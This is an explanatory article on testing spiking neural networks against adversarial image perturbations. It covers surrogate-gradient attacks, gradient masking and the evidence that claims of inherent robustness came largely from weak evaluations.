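# Verifying the adversarial robustness of spiking neural networks before deployment

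## Spiking neural networks and adversarial inputs

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units communicate by short, identical pulses called spikes. Each unit accumulates input over time and emits a spike only when the total reaches a set firing threshold. In a conventional network, each unit turns its inputs into a continuous number and passes it on immediately. Deng, Yu and colleagues explain in their survey *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) that the two kinds of network can have the same wiring but differ in their units.

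Spiking neural networks are attractive because they can use less energy than conventional ones. A spiking unit only adds a stored weight when a spike arrives, and has nothing to add when none does, whereas a conventional unit multiplies before it adds. This saves energy only on chips that exploit the difference, called neuromorphic chips. *Evaluating Spiking MoveNet Deployability for Near-Future Onboard Spiking Satellite Pose Estimation* (Courtois, Marabotto and colleagues, 2026) cites a gain of about six times on such hardware, but adds that the chip must keep updating every neuron's stored state, which limits the benefit.

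Like conventional neural networks, SNNs can give a wrong answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Developers who plan to use an SNN in a vehicle or spacecraft need to know beforehand whether such changes exist for their network and how large they have to be.

### Uses and chips

SNNs have so far been applied to image and speech recognition, object detection and autonomous driving, according to Deng and colleagues, mostly in research. In 2026, Courtois and colleagues built an SNN that locates 26 points on a satellite in a camera image, so that an approaching spacecraft can work out the satellite's position and orientation. It uses on average 2.2 times fewer multiply-and-add operations than the non-spiking version. This comparison relies on counting operations because the best-matching chip design, an accelerator named SPLEAT, has only experimental support for one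 of the network's layer types.

In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an SNN to steer a simulated robot through indoor rooms and ran its image-processing part on a real chip, Thruster-V2. Processing one camera image took about 3.4 seconds (about 2.13 billion clock cycles at 625 MHz) and used 3.9 joules. That is too slow for most moving robots, though the team had put compatibility ahead of speed.

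Intel's Loihi 2 research chip holds about a million neurons, and the Hala Point machine at Sandia National Laboratories connects 1,152 of these chips, according to *Spiking Neural Dedispersion* (2026), a study of detecting radio bursts. SpiNNaker2 is a many-core processor that runs both spiking and conventional networks (*The SpiNNaker2 chip*, 2026). Most neuromorphic chips are digital, and the list in *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) includes only one analogue or mixed-signal family, BrainScaleS.

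The Dutch firm Innatera launched Pulsar, a microcontroller for doorbells, presence detectors and similar sensors, in May 2025. IEEE Spectrum reported at the time that neuromorphic devices had not found widespread use. In October 2026 Courtois and colleagues still listed Pulsar, Akida and Speck as being in the research phase. No platform dominates the market, and Deng and colleagues note that researchers therefore evaluate most SNNs for small devices on ordinary processors.

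### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most SNNs use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron or a variant of it. The neuron stores one number, its membrane potential, and updates it at discrete time steps. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the update takes three lines:

V(t) = λ · U(t−1) + I(t)

S(t) = 1 if V(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

U(t) = V(t) · (1 − S(t))

The top line adds the input at step t, I(t), to what remains of the neuron's previous potential after leakage. I(t) is usually a weighted sum of the spikes from the previous layer, and the leak factor λ is the fraction of the potential kept from one step to the next. In the middle line, the neuron emits a spike, S(t) = 1, if its potential has reached the threshold θ. The bottom line resets the potential to zero if the neuron has just fired and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

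If a neuron has λ = 0.5 and θ = 1 and receives the same input at every step, then V(t) = 0.5 · V(t−1) + input until the first spike.

| Step | Potential with input 0.60 | Potential with input 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 1.05, spike, reset to 0 | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.06875, spike, reset to 0 |

Cutting the input by 5 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.57, delays the spike by one step. Whether this delay matters depends on the time window T, which is the number of steps the network spends on one input before it gives its answer. With T = 3, the neuron sends one spike for an input of 0.60 and none for 0.57. With T = 12, it sends four spikes for 0.60 and three for 0.57.

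The small cut is enough because it accumulates. Half of the shortfall at each step carries over to the next, so lowering the input by 0.03 lowers the potential by 0.03 at step 1, 0.045 at step 2 and 0.0525 at step 3, where the potential had been only 0.05 above the threshold. A cut of 0.02 accumulates to 0.035 by step 3 and leaves the spike where it was. Zhang and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind for the recurrent layer of their network: the spikes do not change as long as the accumulated disturbance stays smaller than every neuron's distance from the threshold at every step. A small disturbance therefore either leaves a spiking neuron's output unchanged or adds, removes or moves a spike. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the fragility of directly trained SNNs to the neurons whose potential lies near the threshold,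 because minor disturbances change whether they fire.

The threshold, leak factor, time window and neuron type of an SNN are its structural parameters, the settings of the spiking model other than its weights, and they also affect robustness. A value taken from one paper may not work the same way in another, because the neuron equations can differ. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply the input term by 1 − λ in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*. With that change, a constant input of 0.60 can never raise the potential above 0.60, so the neuron in the table would never fire.

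### From pictures and events to spikes

A photograph has no time dimension, so the network needs a rule for presenting it over T steps. Direct encoding inputs the same pixel values at every step, and the first layer turns them into spikes, much as the neuron above did with its constant input. Courtois and colleagues use direct encoding with five steps.

Rate encoding, also called Poisson encoding, turns each pixel into random spikes whose frequency increases with its brightness. In the simplest form, a pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1 spikes at each step with probability x, so a brightness of 0.75 gives about six spikes in eight steps. Rate-encoded networks often run for hundreds of steps because the average spike rate takes time to settle. Time-to-first-spike encoding allows each pixel one spike, and brighter pixels spike earlier. Deng and colleagues give the linear version as t =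 T · (1 − x). With T = 8, a pixel of brightness 0.75 spikes at step 2 and one of brightness 0.25 at step 6.

The choice of encoding matters for testing. Under direct encoding, a change to a pixel repeats at every time step and can accumulate, as in the table. Under rate encoding, the change affects only the probability of a spike. Because the spikes are random, the network may give different outputs for the same image on two runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Time-to-first-spike encoding with whole time steps removes most tiny changes, but a few still move a spike by one step.

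Some sensors, such as event cameras, produce events directly. Each pixel of an event camera independently reports the time and direction of each change in brightness it detects. Software then usually sorts the events into T time bins. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integer grids, which hold the number of events per pixel and bin, from binary grids, which record only whether there was an event. An entry in a binary grid cannot be changed slightly, so an attacker has to add, delete or move whole events.

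### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered version x′ of a natural input x is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′, where D is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. Together, D and ε define the attack budget, the set of changes the attacker can make. The definition needs this limit because a large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and "8" would then be the correct answer.

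Work on SNNs commonly uses three distances to measure δ, the list of changes an attacker makes to an input, with one number per pixel. The l∞ distance is the largest single change, regardless of sign, the l1 distance is the sum of all changes, also regardless of sign, and the l0 distance is the number of pixels changed. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens five others by 0.02 each, the l∞ distance is 0.1, the l1 distance is 0.2 and the l0 distance is 6. An l∞ budget permits a faint change everywhere, while an l0 budget permits drastic changes in a few places, so the l0 budget suits binary event grids. Yu and colleagues apply the same three measures to changes in timing. Their attacker can shift events in time but can't add or remove them, and the budget limits the longest shift, the total of all shifts or the number of events shifted.

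Small changes to individual inputs do damage because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calculates the effect on a unit that sums n inputs with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε · m · n, which grows with the number of inputs while the l∞ distance stays at ε. Suppose the neuron in the table receives a 28 by 28 pixel image under direct encoding, with weights of average size 0.01 and no pixel already at the end of its range. Moving each of the 784 pixels by one grey level (1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can store) moves the neuron's input by 0.031. That is enough to lower the input from 0.60 to below 0.57 and delay the spike past step 3. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, so a network that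 tolerates noise well may still fail under attack.

Besides setting a budget that limits what the attacker may do, an evaluation makes an assumption about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its weights, and *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters* (El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) also includes the threshold and the time window. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most query the model and read its outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

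### Gradient attacks

White-box attackers mostly use calculus. Let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct label and L(f(x), y) the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output fits the label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, pixel by pixel, how the loss responds to a small increase in brightness. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in the harmful direction:

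x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)))

Here "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, and "clip" keeps brightness between 0 and 1. The method is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest harmful change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

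x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)))

The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest input inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget, and a careful tester restarts it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it on conventional, non-spiking networks from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated, more harmful inputs might still exist.

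Both formulas are hard to apply to an SNN because the spike function has no useful derivative. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the function jumps and the derivative is undefined. In the table, lowering the input from 0.60 to 0.599 leaves the spike at step 3, so the derivative there is zero, even though lowering the input to 0.57 removes the spike. The gradient of the loss is built from products of such derivatives along the paths from output to input, so it is also zero. FGSM then returns the picture unchanged, and a naive tester would record perfect robustness. Attackers therefore use a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute for the derivative that is also needed to train SNNs, but a badly chosen surrogate is itself a source of error.

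### Testing, certifying and assuring

Suppose an SNN still classifies 600 of 1,000 test pictures correctly after a PGD attack. Its robust accuracy is then 60 per cent. For each of the other 400 that the network classified correctly before the attack, PGD has found a permitted change that alters the answer, which proves that the network is not robust on that picture. A stronger attack might also succeed on some of the 600, so 60 per cent is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a near-copy of the model with a known adversarial example planted in it. If the attack misses that example, its failures on the original model are weak evidence of robustness. If it finds the example, there is one less reason to doubt the attack, but this does not prove that the network is robust on the 600 pictures.

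Testing with random changes is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure.

Showing that no harmful input exists within the budget requires a proof, because the claim covers every permitted x′, including those that no attack has tried. A certificate guarantees this for a given input. The neuron in the table has one for its first three steps. If the input of 0.60 varies by at most 0.02 at each step, in any pattern, the potential shifts by at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035, while its distances from the threshold are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The only spike therefore stays at step 3. Useful bounds are much harder to get for whole networks, in which thousands of neurons pass such shifts on to one another. A certificate also applies only to the model, input and budget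 for which it was derived.

Whether the system is safe in use is a separate question of assurance, and neither a failed attack nor a certificate is enough to settle it alone. Distance budgets are used for convenience. Carlini and colleagues call them a highly limited model of real threats and say that robustness within them does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, though a network that fails within them will almost certainly fail outside them too. It is therefore easier to justify rejecting a network on the basis of such results than approving it.

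The network is also only one part of a machine. Zhang and colleagues tested their spiking image encoder on pictures degraded by blur, noise and poor light rather than by attacks. When classifying single pictures, the spiking encoder kept 45 per cent of its clean accuracy, against 49 per cent for the conventional encoder. A second experiment measured how often the complete robot found its target object. With degraded vision, the spiking system kept 40 per cent of its clean success rate and the conventional one kept 27 per cent, so the ranking of the encoders did not predict the ranking of the robots. The spiking robot still failed to reach its object about six times in seven with degraded vision, so its better ranking does not mean much for safety.

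## Attack experiments and the problem of unreliable gradients

In 2019 and 2020, two research groups reported that SNNs withstand adversarial inputs better than conventional networks, even without being trained to. Other groups then used better gradients to attack SNNs, and little of the advantage remained.

### Early claims of inherent robustness

*Is Spiking Secure?* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) compared an SNN with a conventional network that had the same number of layers and neurons. On handwritten digits, the SNN was 96.2 per cent accurate and the conventional network 97.1 per cent. In each round, the black-box attack tested whether brightening or darkening each pixel in a small window made a chosen wrong answer more likely, then changed the ten pixels that helped most. It stopped when the total change passed a set limit. Changes in flat areas of the picture counted more towards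 that limit because people notice them more easily.

Marchisio and colleagues report results for a single picture, a 5 that they tried to turn into a 3. The conventional network classified it as a 3 after 14 rounds with a window of 5 by 5 pixels and after 11 rounds with 7 by 7. The SNN never did so with the small window, and with the large one it classified the picture as a 3 in round 9 but as a 5 again in round 10. They ended by asking what makes SNNs more robust to such attacks, but one picture cannot show that SNNs are more robust. The figures also allow the opposite reading, since in the larger window the SNN failed at a distance of 10.9 and the conventional network not until 21.2. The SNN's input spikes were also random, so a pixel's effect on a single run was partly chance, and a search that ranks pixels by such runs may choose poor ones.

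Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, tested two SNNs with rate encoding on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They converted one SNN from a trained conventional network and trained the other directly with spikes. To get a gradient, they copied the SNN's weights into a conventional network and attacked the copy. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or eight grey levels, white-box FGSM lowered accuracy by 27.8 percentage points for the conventional network, 43.5 for the converted SNN and 35.5 for the directly trained SNN. The SNNs lost less accuracy than the conventional network in black-box tests, where the harmful inputs came from a separately trained network, and in white-box tests that aimed at a particular wrong answer.

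A year later the group switched to surrogate gradients and seven-step PGD. In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) found that on a small CIFAR-10 network the white-box attack left the directly trained SNN with 3.8 per cent accuracy and the conventional network with 1.8 per cent. Under the black-box attack the SNN kept 16.0 per cent and the conventional network 9.3. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the conventional network did better under the white-box attack, with 8.5 per cent to the SNN's 6.3. The group attributed the SNN's lead on the other tests to the coarseness of rate-encoded input and the neurons' leak, and limited the conclusion to gradient-based attacks on the kinds of network they had tried.

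A network that misclassifies 96 of 100 attacked pictures is robust only in comparison with weaker networks. The two studies' results on attack strength also conflict. In 2019, adversarial inputs built from SNNs did more damage than those built from conventional networks. In 2020, they did less. FGSM inputs from a conventional network cut a conventional target's accuracy to 18.9 per cent, while those from a directly trained SNN cut it only to 31.3 per cent. Both the network layouts and the method of computing the SNN's gradient had changed, so the measured strength of an attack may have depended on the gradient method.

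The black-box lead is harder to dismiss, because it shrank but did not vanish when a second SNN supplied the harmful inputs (17.0 per cent accuracy against 13.8). Still, a black-box test of this kind measures how well harmful inputs transfer from one network to another, and the white-box result for the same SNN had already shown that such inputs existed for nearly every picture. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) concluded that ordinary training was not enough to bring out the supposed robustness under direct encoding, and proposed a defence that adds crafted noise to the input during training.

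### How a surrogate gradient misleads an attack

When an attacker uses a surrogate gradient, the network still computes its answer with real spikes. The surrogate enters only on the way back, when the attacker works out how the loss depends on the input. A common choice is the arctan surrogate. If x is the distance of the membrane potential from the threshold and α is the sharpness, it is

g(x) = α / (2 · (1 + (π · α · x / 2)²))

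With α = 2 this becomes 1 / (1 + (πx)²), which is 1 at the threshold and about 0.09 at a distance of 1. The gradient contains one such factor for each spiking layer, so a path through three neurons at distance 1 scales the gradient by about 0.0008, ignoring the weights.

The gradient shrinks by different amounts along different paths. Equal shrinkage would do no harm, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. But a path through three neurons at distance 0.1 from the threshold keeps about 0.75 of its gradient, almost a thousand times as much as a path through three neurons at distance 1. The total gradient therefore reflects mainly the neurons near the threshold and contains almost no information about others that would cross it after a few more steps of the attack. Some surrogates exclude neurons entirely, such as a triangular one that falls to zero at distance 1 and removes every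 neuron beyond that point.

Widening the surrogate derivative lets neurons far from the firing threshold contribute to the gradient again, but it also includes neurons whose spiking no permitted perturbation could change. The best width depends on how far the membrane potentials lie from the threshold, which differs between networks and images. If the surrogate fits poorly, the attack fails even though adversarial inputs exist. In this case, called gradient masking, the network appears robust because the attacker's gradients are useless.

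In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient affects an attack's success. They attacked the same trained SNNs using seven different surrogates and kept everything else fixed. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

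| Surrogate used in the attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-100, HIRE-SNN defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| Complementary error function | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 37.9% |
| Rectangular | 75.1% | 94.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 26.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 80.8% |

A tester who chose the fast sigmoid surrogate would have reported that the undefended network withstands the attack on more than 80 per cent of pictures, but with arctan the figure is about 5 per cent. The defended network looks strong under the piecewise exponential surrogate and has almost no robustness under the piecewise linear one. When Xu and colleagues attacked it with the surrogate used in the defence, they succeeded on 68.0 per cent of the pictures, so a tester who knew how the developer trained the network and used the same surrogate would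 still have underestimated the weakness.

No surrogate was best in every case. The piecewise exponential surrogate gave weak attacks on most of the CIFAR networks but the strongest ones on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The differences between surrogates were smaller for networks with real robustness. For one SNN, trained on attacked pictures and a large amount of generated data, the attacks caused errors on between 34.1 and 56.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures it had classified correctly, depending on the surrogate. This robustness came with an accuracy of only 66.8 per cent on clean pictures.

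### Several surrogates, and gradients of rates

The simplest remedy is to attack every picture using several surrogates and count it as robust only if every attack fails. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, did this by varying the shape and parameters of the surrogate. They found that attacks using only the training surrogate could make SNNs look more robust than conventional networks, and they attributed earlier claims of that kind to shallow networks and naive evaluation. If an attack with one surrogate succeeds on pictures 1 to 60 of 100 and an attack with another succeeds on pictures 21 to 80, each has a success rate of 60 per cent, but only 20 pictures survive both.

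*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses such an ensemble with FGSM, PGD and two forms of Auto-PGD, running ten PGD steps separately for each surrogate. It also uses Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradient. If such a search succeeds on images that the white-box attack could not break, the white-box gradients were poor.

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, avoided the spike function. They first tested whether trained SNNs use spike timing by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes, which preserves their number but destroys their timing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.06 to 92.21 per cent in one network. Even on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of the same pictures, it fell only from 77.0 to 75.4 per cent. The networks were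 therefore carrying most of their information in spike rates.

An attacker can therefore compute gradients as if each neuron turned an average input into an average firing rate. The curve relating input to rate has flat and vertical stretches, so Bu and colleagues replaced it with straight lines. For a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.9, the slope of these lines is 0.2 for the weakest inputs, about 0.52 for inputs up to twice the threshold, and zero beyond that. Over three layers, a slope of 0.52 reduces the gradient to 14 per cent of its original size.

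On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with direct encoding, this rate gradient raised the success rate of single-step FGSM on correctly classified pictures from 86.3 to 93.7 per cent. Five-step PGD succeeded on more than 99 per cent with either gradient. The team also compared SNNs with leak factors from 0.5 to 1 against a conventional network under FGSM. The SNNs' results scattered around the conventional network's when the attack used ordinary surrogate gradients, but every SNN did worse than the conventional network when it used rate gradients. This is the most direct evidence against inherent robustness, at least for SNNs built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that communicate through rates.

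Two later methods tried to recover information that firing rates omit. Hao and colleagues (2023) combined rate and timing information in an attack called HART, whose derivation assumes a particular neuron model. A trained SNN runs without the surrogate gradient used in training, so an attacker may not know which surrogate the developer chose. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a potential-dependent surrogate, whose width is set by the spread of the membrane potentials. The method calculates that spread over a batch of images, so an image with unusual potentials gets a surrogate fitted to the others.

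### A surrogate that adapts to each neuron

Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, fit the surrogate to every neuron separately, at each time step and for each picture. They start from a measure of how far a neuron lies in the tail of its surrogate:

G(x) = the area under g between −|x| and |x|

The total area under g is 1, so G runs from 0 to 1. When G is near 1, nearly all of the surrogate's area lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does, and the neuron receives little gradient. For the arctan surrogate with sharpness 2, G is 0.80 at distance 1. The exact derivative of the spike function has G = 1 at every distance except zero, so it gives no gradient at those distances.

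A sharper surrogate resembles the real spike function more closely but pushes G towards 1. The aim is the sharpest surrogate that keeps the average of G below a chosen limit A. Because g never rises as one moves away from the threshold, G climbs steeply at first and then flattens. For a curve of that shape, the average of G over many distances is never more than G at the average distance. It is therefore enough to keep G at the average distance below A, which gives a bound on the sharpness:

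α ≤ ω / (average distance from the threshold)

The constant ω depends only on A and the surrogate's shape. For arctan it is (2/π) · tan(πA/2), or about 3.07 when A = 0.87. Using the largest permitted α makes the surrogate narrow for neurons that stay near the threshold and wide for those far from it. The table shows the effect for neurons that stay at a constant distance from the threshold.

| Distance from threshold | Gradient factor with α fixed at 2 | Adapted α | Gradient factor with adapted α |
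|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 307 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 31 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 3.1 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.0063 |

The fixed surrogate gives nearly the same gradient factor to a neuron 0.01 from its firing threshold as to one 0.1 away, although the first is far easier to flip. Between distances of 1 and 10, it cuts the factor about ninetyfold. The adapted surrogate always cuts the factor to a tenth when the distance grows tenfold.

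The average distance changes as the attack alters the picture, so Wang and colleagues estimate it as they go. With u for the neuron's current distance, each iteration updates a running average M and a running deviation D, and then sets the sharpness:

M ← 0.9 · M + 0.1 · |u|

D ← 0.9 · D + 0.1 · | |u| − M |

α = ω / (M + 1.5 · D)

The deviation term lowers the sharpness for neurons whose potential fluctuates. The result is called the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG). The estimate M starts at 1, so for a neuron at a steady distance of 0.2, M is still 0.48 after ten iterations and takes about fifty to reach 0.20. A short attack would therefore gain little from ASSG.

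### A step rule for unreliable gradients

Even with the better surrogate, PGD and Auto-PGD did not fully converge after hundreds of iterations. Plain PGD moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full step, whether the gradient has pointed the same way ten times running or has changed sign each time. Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one they call stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD). If g now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and η for the maximum step, each iteration computes

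m ← 0.5 · m + g / ‖g‖₁

v ← 0.8 · v + g² / ‖g²‖₁

x ← Π(x + clip(η · m / √v, −η, η))

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values over all pixels, and a tiny constant, omitted above, prevents division by zero. The quantity m tracks the direction of recent gradients, and v tracks their size regardless of sign. Suppose two pixels have gradients of equal, constant size, but one keeps its sign and the other alternates. Both have the same v, but m settles at three times the size for the steady pixel, which therefore moves three times as far. Clipping limits each pixel's movement to η per step. Without clipping, a similar rule did well in short attacks but did worse than Auto-PGD in long ones.

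### How much robustness disappeared

Wang and colleagues do not define the success rate in the paper or the supplement, but their figures show that it is a share of all the test pictures, including those that the network had misclassified before the attack. Their standard CIFAR-10 model classifies 78.69 per cent of the pictures correctly, or 7,869 of the usual 10,000 test pictures. The reported success rate of 75.11 per cent cannot be a share of those 7,869, since 5,910 successes would give 75.10 per cent and 5,911 would give 75.12. Robust accuracy is therefore 100 per cent minus the success rate.

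All the SNNs in the next table had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. Every attack uses SA-PGD with 100 iterations and a budget of 8/255, and only the surrogate differs.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Success, training surrogate | Success, ASSG | Robust accuracy, training surrogate | Robust accuracy, ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.69% | 75.11% | 88.44% | 24.89% | 11.56% |
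| With regularised weights | 80.03% | 70.99% | 86.44% | 29.01% | 13.56% |
| With a penalty for dense gradients | 77.93% | 60.37% | 77.00% | 39.63% | 23.00% |
| TRADES, which balances accuracy and robustness | 81.06% | 66.24% | 79.56% | 33.76% | 20.44% |
| Parallel spiking neurons | 77.37% | 78.62% | 98.56% | 21.38% | 1.44% |

The first four models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and rank in the same order under the stronger attack, though each loses 13 to 17 points of robust accuracy. The last model uses parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and combine the inputs of all time steps at once. It seemed only slightly less robust than the standard model when attacked with the training surrogate, but it had almost no robustness when attacked with ASSG. HART was the least effective attack on this model. Its success rate was 43.43 per cent, well below the training surrogate's, presumably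 because it was derived for a different kind of neuron.

A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two networks. When the attack used the training surrogate, a 43-layer network had a robust accuracy of 28.24 per cent and its 19-layer counterpart had 24.89 per cent. With ASSG, the deeper network had 8.57 per cent and the shallower one 11.56 per cent. A developer who relied on the usual attack would have picked the more fragile network. More layers mean more surrogate factors in the gradient, so depth may have hidden the 43-layer network's weakness, though switching to ASSG did not reduce a 31-layer network's accuracy more than the 19-layer network's.

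Attacks using the triangular surrogate from training succeeded 75.11 per cent of the time on the standard model. Simply searching for the best fixed sharpness raised this to 81.07 per cent, and adapting the sharpness to each neuron raised it to 89.53 per cent. Changing the step rule from Auto-PGD to SA-PGD had a smaller effect, increasing success from 84.06 to 88.44 per cent with ASSG. Because a better search cannot correct a misleading gradient, the change made no difference with the training surrogate.

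The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where attacks using the training surrogate already succeeded on 88.26 per cent of the images and attacks using ASSG succeeded on 93.19 per cent. On CIFAR10-DVS, the gains ranged from 2.9 to 13.7 percentage points, depending on how the team had trained the network.

### The number of iterations

In these experiments, the rate gradient of Bu and colleagues and the potential-dependent surrogate of Lun and colleagues both did worse than the plain training surrogate, contrary to the original findings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the attack. The earlier comparisons stopped after ten PGD steps or fewer, when a method that raises the loss quickly at the start can be ahead even if it later stalls. In Wang and colleagues' own loss curves, the training surrogate and HART led early on, and ASSG overtook them later.

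The attack success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations, and the loss under ASSG was only beginning to level off. Many published robust accuracies are based on attacks of about 10 iterations. Computing time is no obstacle to longer attacks on networks of this size. Running 100 iterations on 256 images took 15.4 seconds on one data-centre GPU, so 1,000 iterations on all 10,000 test images would take under two hours.

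Short attacks also affect the adversarial training of SNNs, which usually generates adversarial images with five to ten PGD steps and the same surrogate gradient used in training. The network then learns to withstand inputs that a better attacker would not use, which may partly explain why it loses so much of its robustness under ASSG.

### Averaging over random encodings

ASSG led except on rate-encoded models, where HART did slightly better. On a rate-encoded CIFAR-10 model with four time steps, HART succeeded on 63.60 per cent of all test images and ASSG on 62.84 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 81.15 and 81.01 per cent.

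The attacker faces a second difficulty here because the spikes are random. The gradient differs from run to run, and a gradient computed from one draw may help only against that draw. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several draws before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Wang and colleagues averaged ten draws per step while keeping the surrogate's sharpness fixed, and ran 50 iterations instead of 100. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of about three, the square root of ten.

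The rate-encoded model had a robust accuracy of 36.40 per cent against HART, higher than that of any directly encoded CIFAR-10 model in the table against ASSG. The difference may reflect a real benefit of random input or just a noisier attack. Results from Bu and colleagues suggest that noise accounts for at least some of it. On their rate-encoded network, five-step PGD with surrogate gradients succeeded on 51.9 per cent of the correctly classified pictures, while single-step FGSM with the same budget succeeded on 55.0 per cent. Five steps should do at least as well as one, so this result suggests that the gradients were bad. When they doubled the number of time steps used to compute the rate gradient, which averages out some of the randomness, FGSM's success rate rose from 58.0 to 60.5 per cent. A tester of a rate-encoded SNN should therefore keep increasing the number of random draws until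 the success rate stops rising.

### Do sparse gradients make a network robust?

A gradient is sparse if many of its entries are zero. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, argue that some SNNs are robust without any defence because their gradients are sparse. Under seven-step PGD at 8/255, their best undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 40.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.71 per cent for a published defence. However, the undefended network was far less accurate on clean images, at 73.34 per cent compared with 92.69 per cent.

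They support the argument with an experiment on pooling, the step that condenses neighbouring values into one. Max pooling keeps only the largest value and sends no gradient to the rest, while average pooling sends some gradient to every value. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling in an 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD attack fell from 34.33 to 25.72 per cent and clean accuracy rose from 73.78 to 75.76 per cent. They also checked that gradient size remained stable, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

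However, gradient masking would produce the same outcome. If max pooling deprives the attacker of useful gradients, PGD gets weaker and measured accuracy rises, even if there are no fewer harmful inputs. A stable gradient size does not rule this out, because a gradient of normal size can still point in a poor direction. The attacks were limited to FGSM and seven-step PGD, and the only surrogate reported was an arctan with sharpness 2.

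The idea itself is also problematic because the number of non-zero entries in the gradient depends on the surrogate, since the exact derivative of an SNN's output is zero almost everywhere. A triangular surrogate produces exact zeros for neurons whose membrane potential is far from the firing threshold, but an arctan surrogate does not. Switching between them therefore changes the gradient's sparsity without changing the trained network or its adversarial examples.

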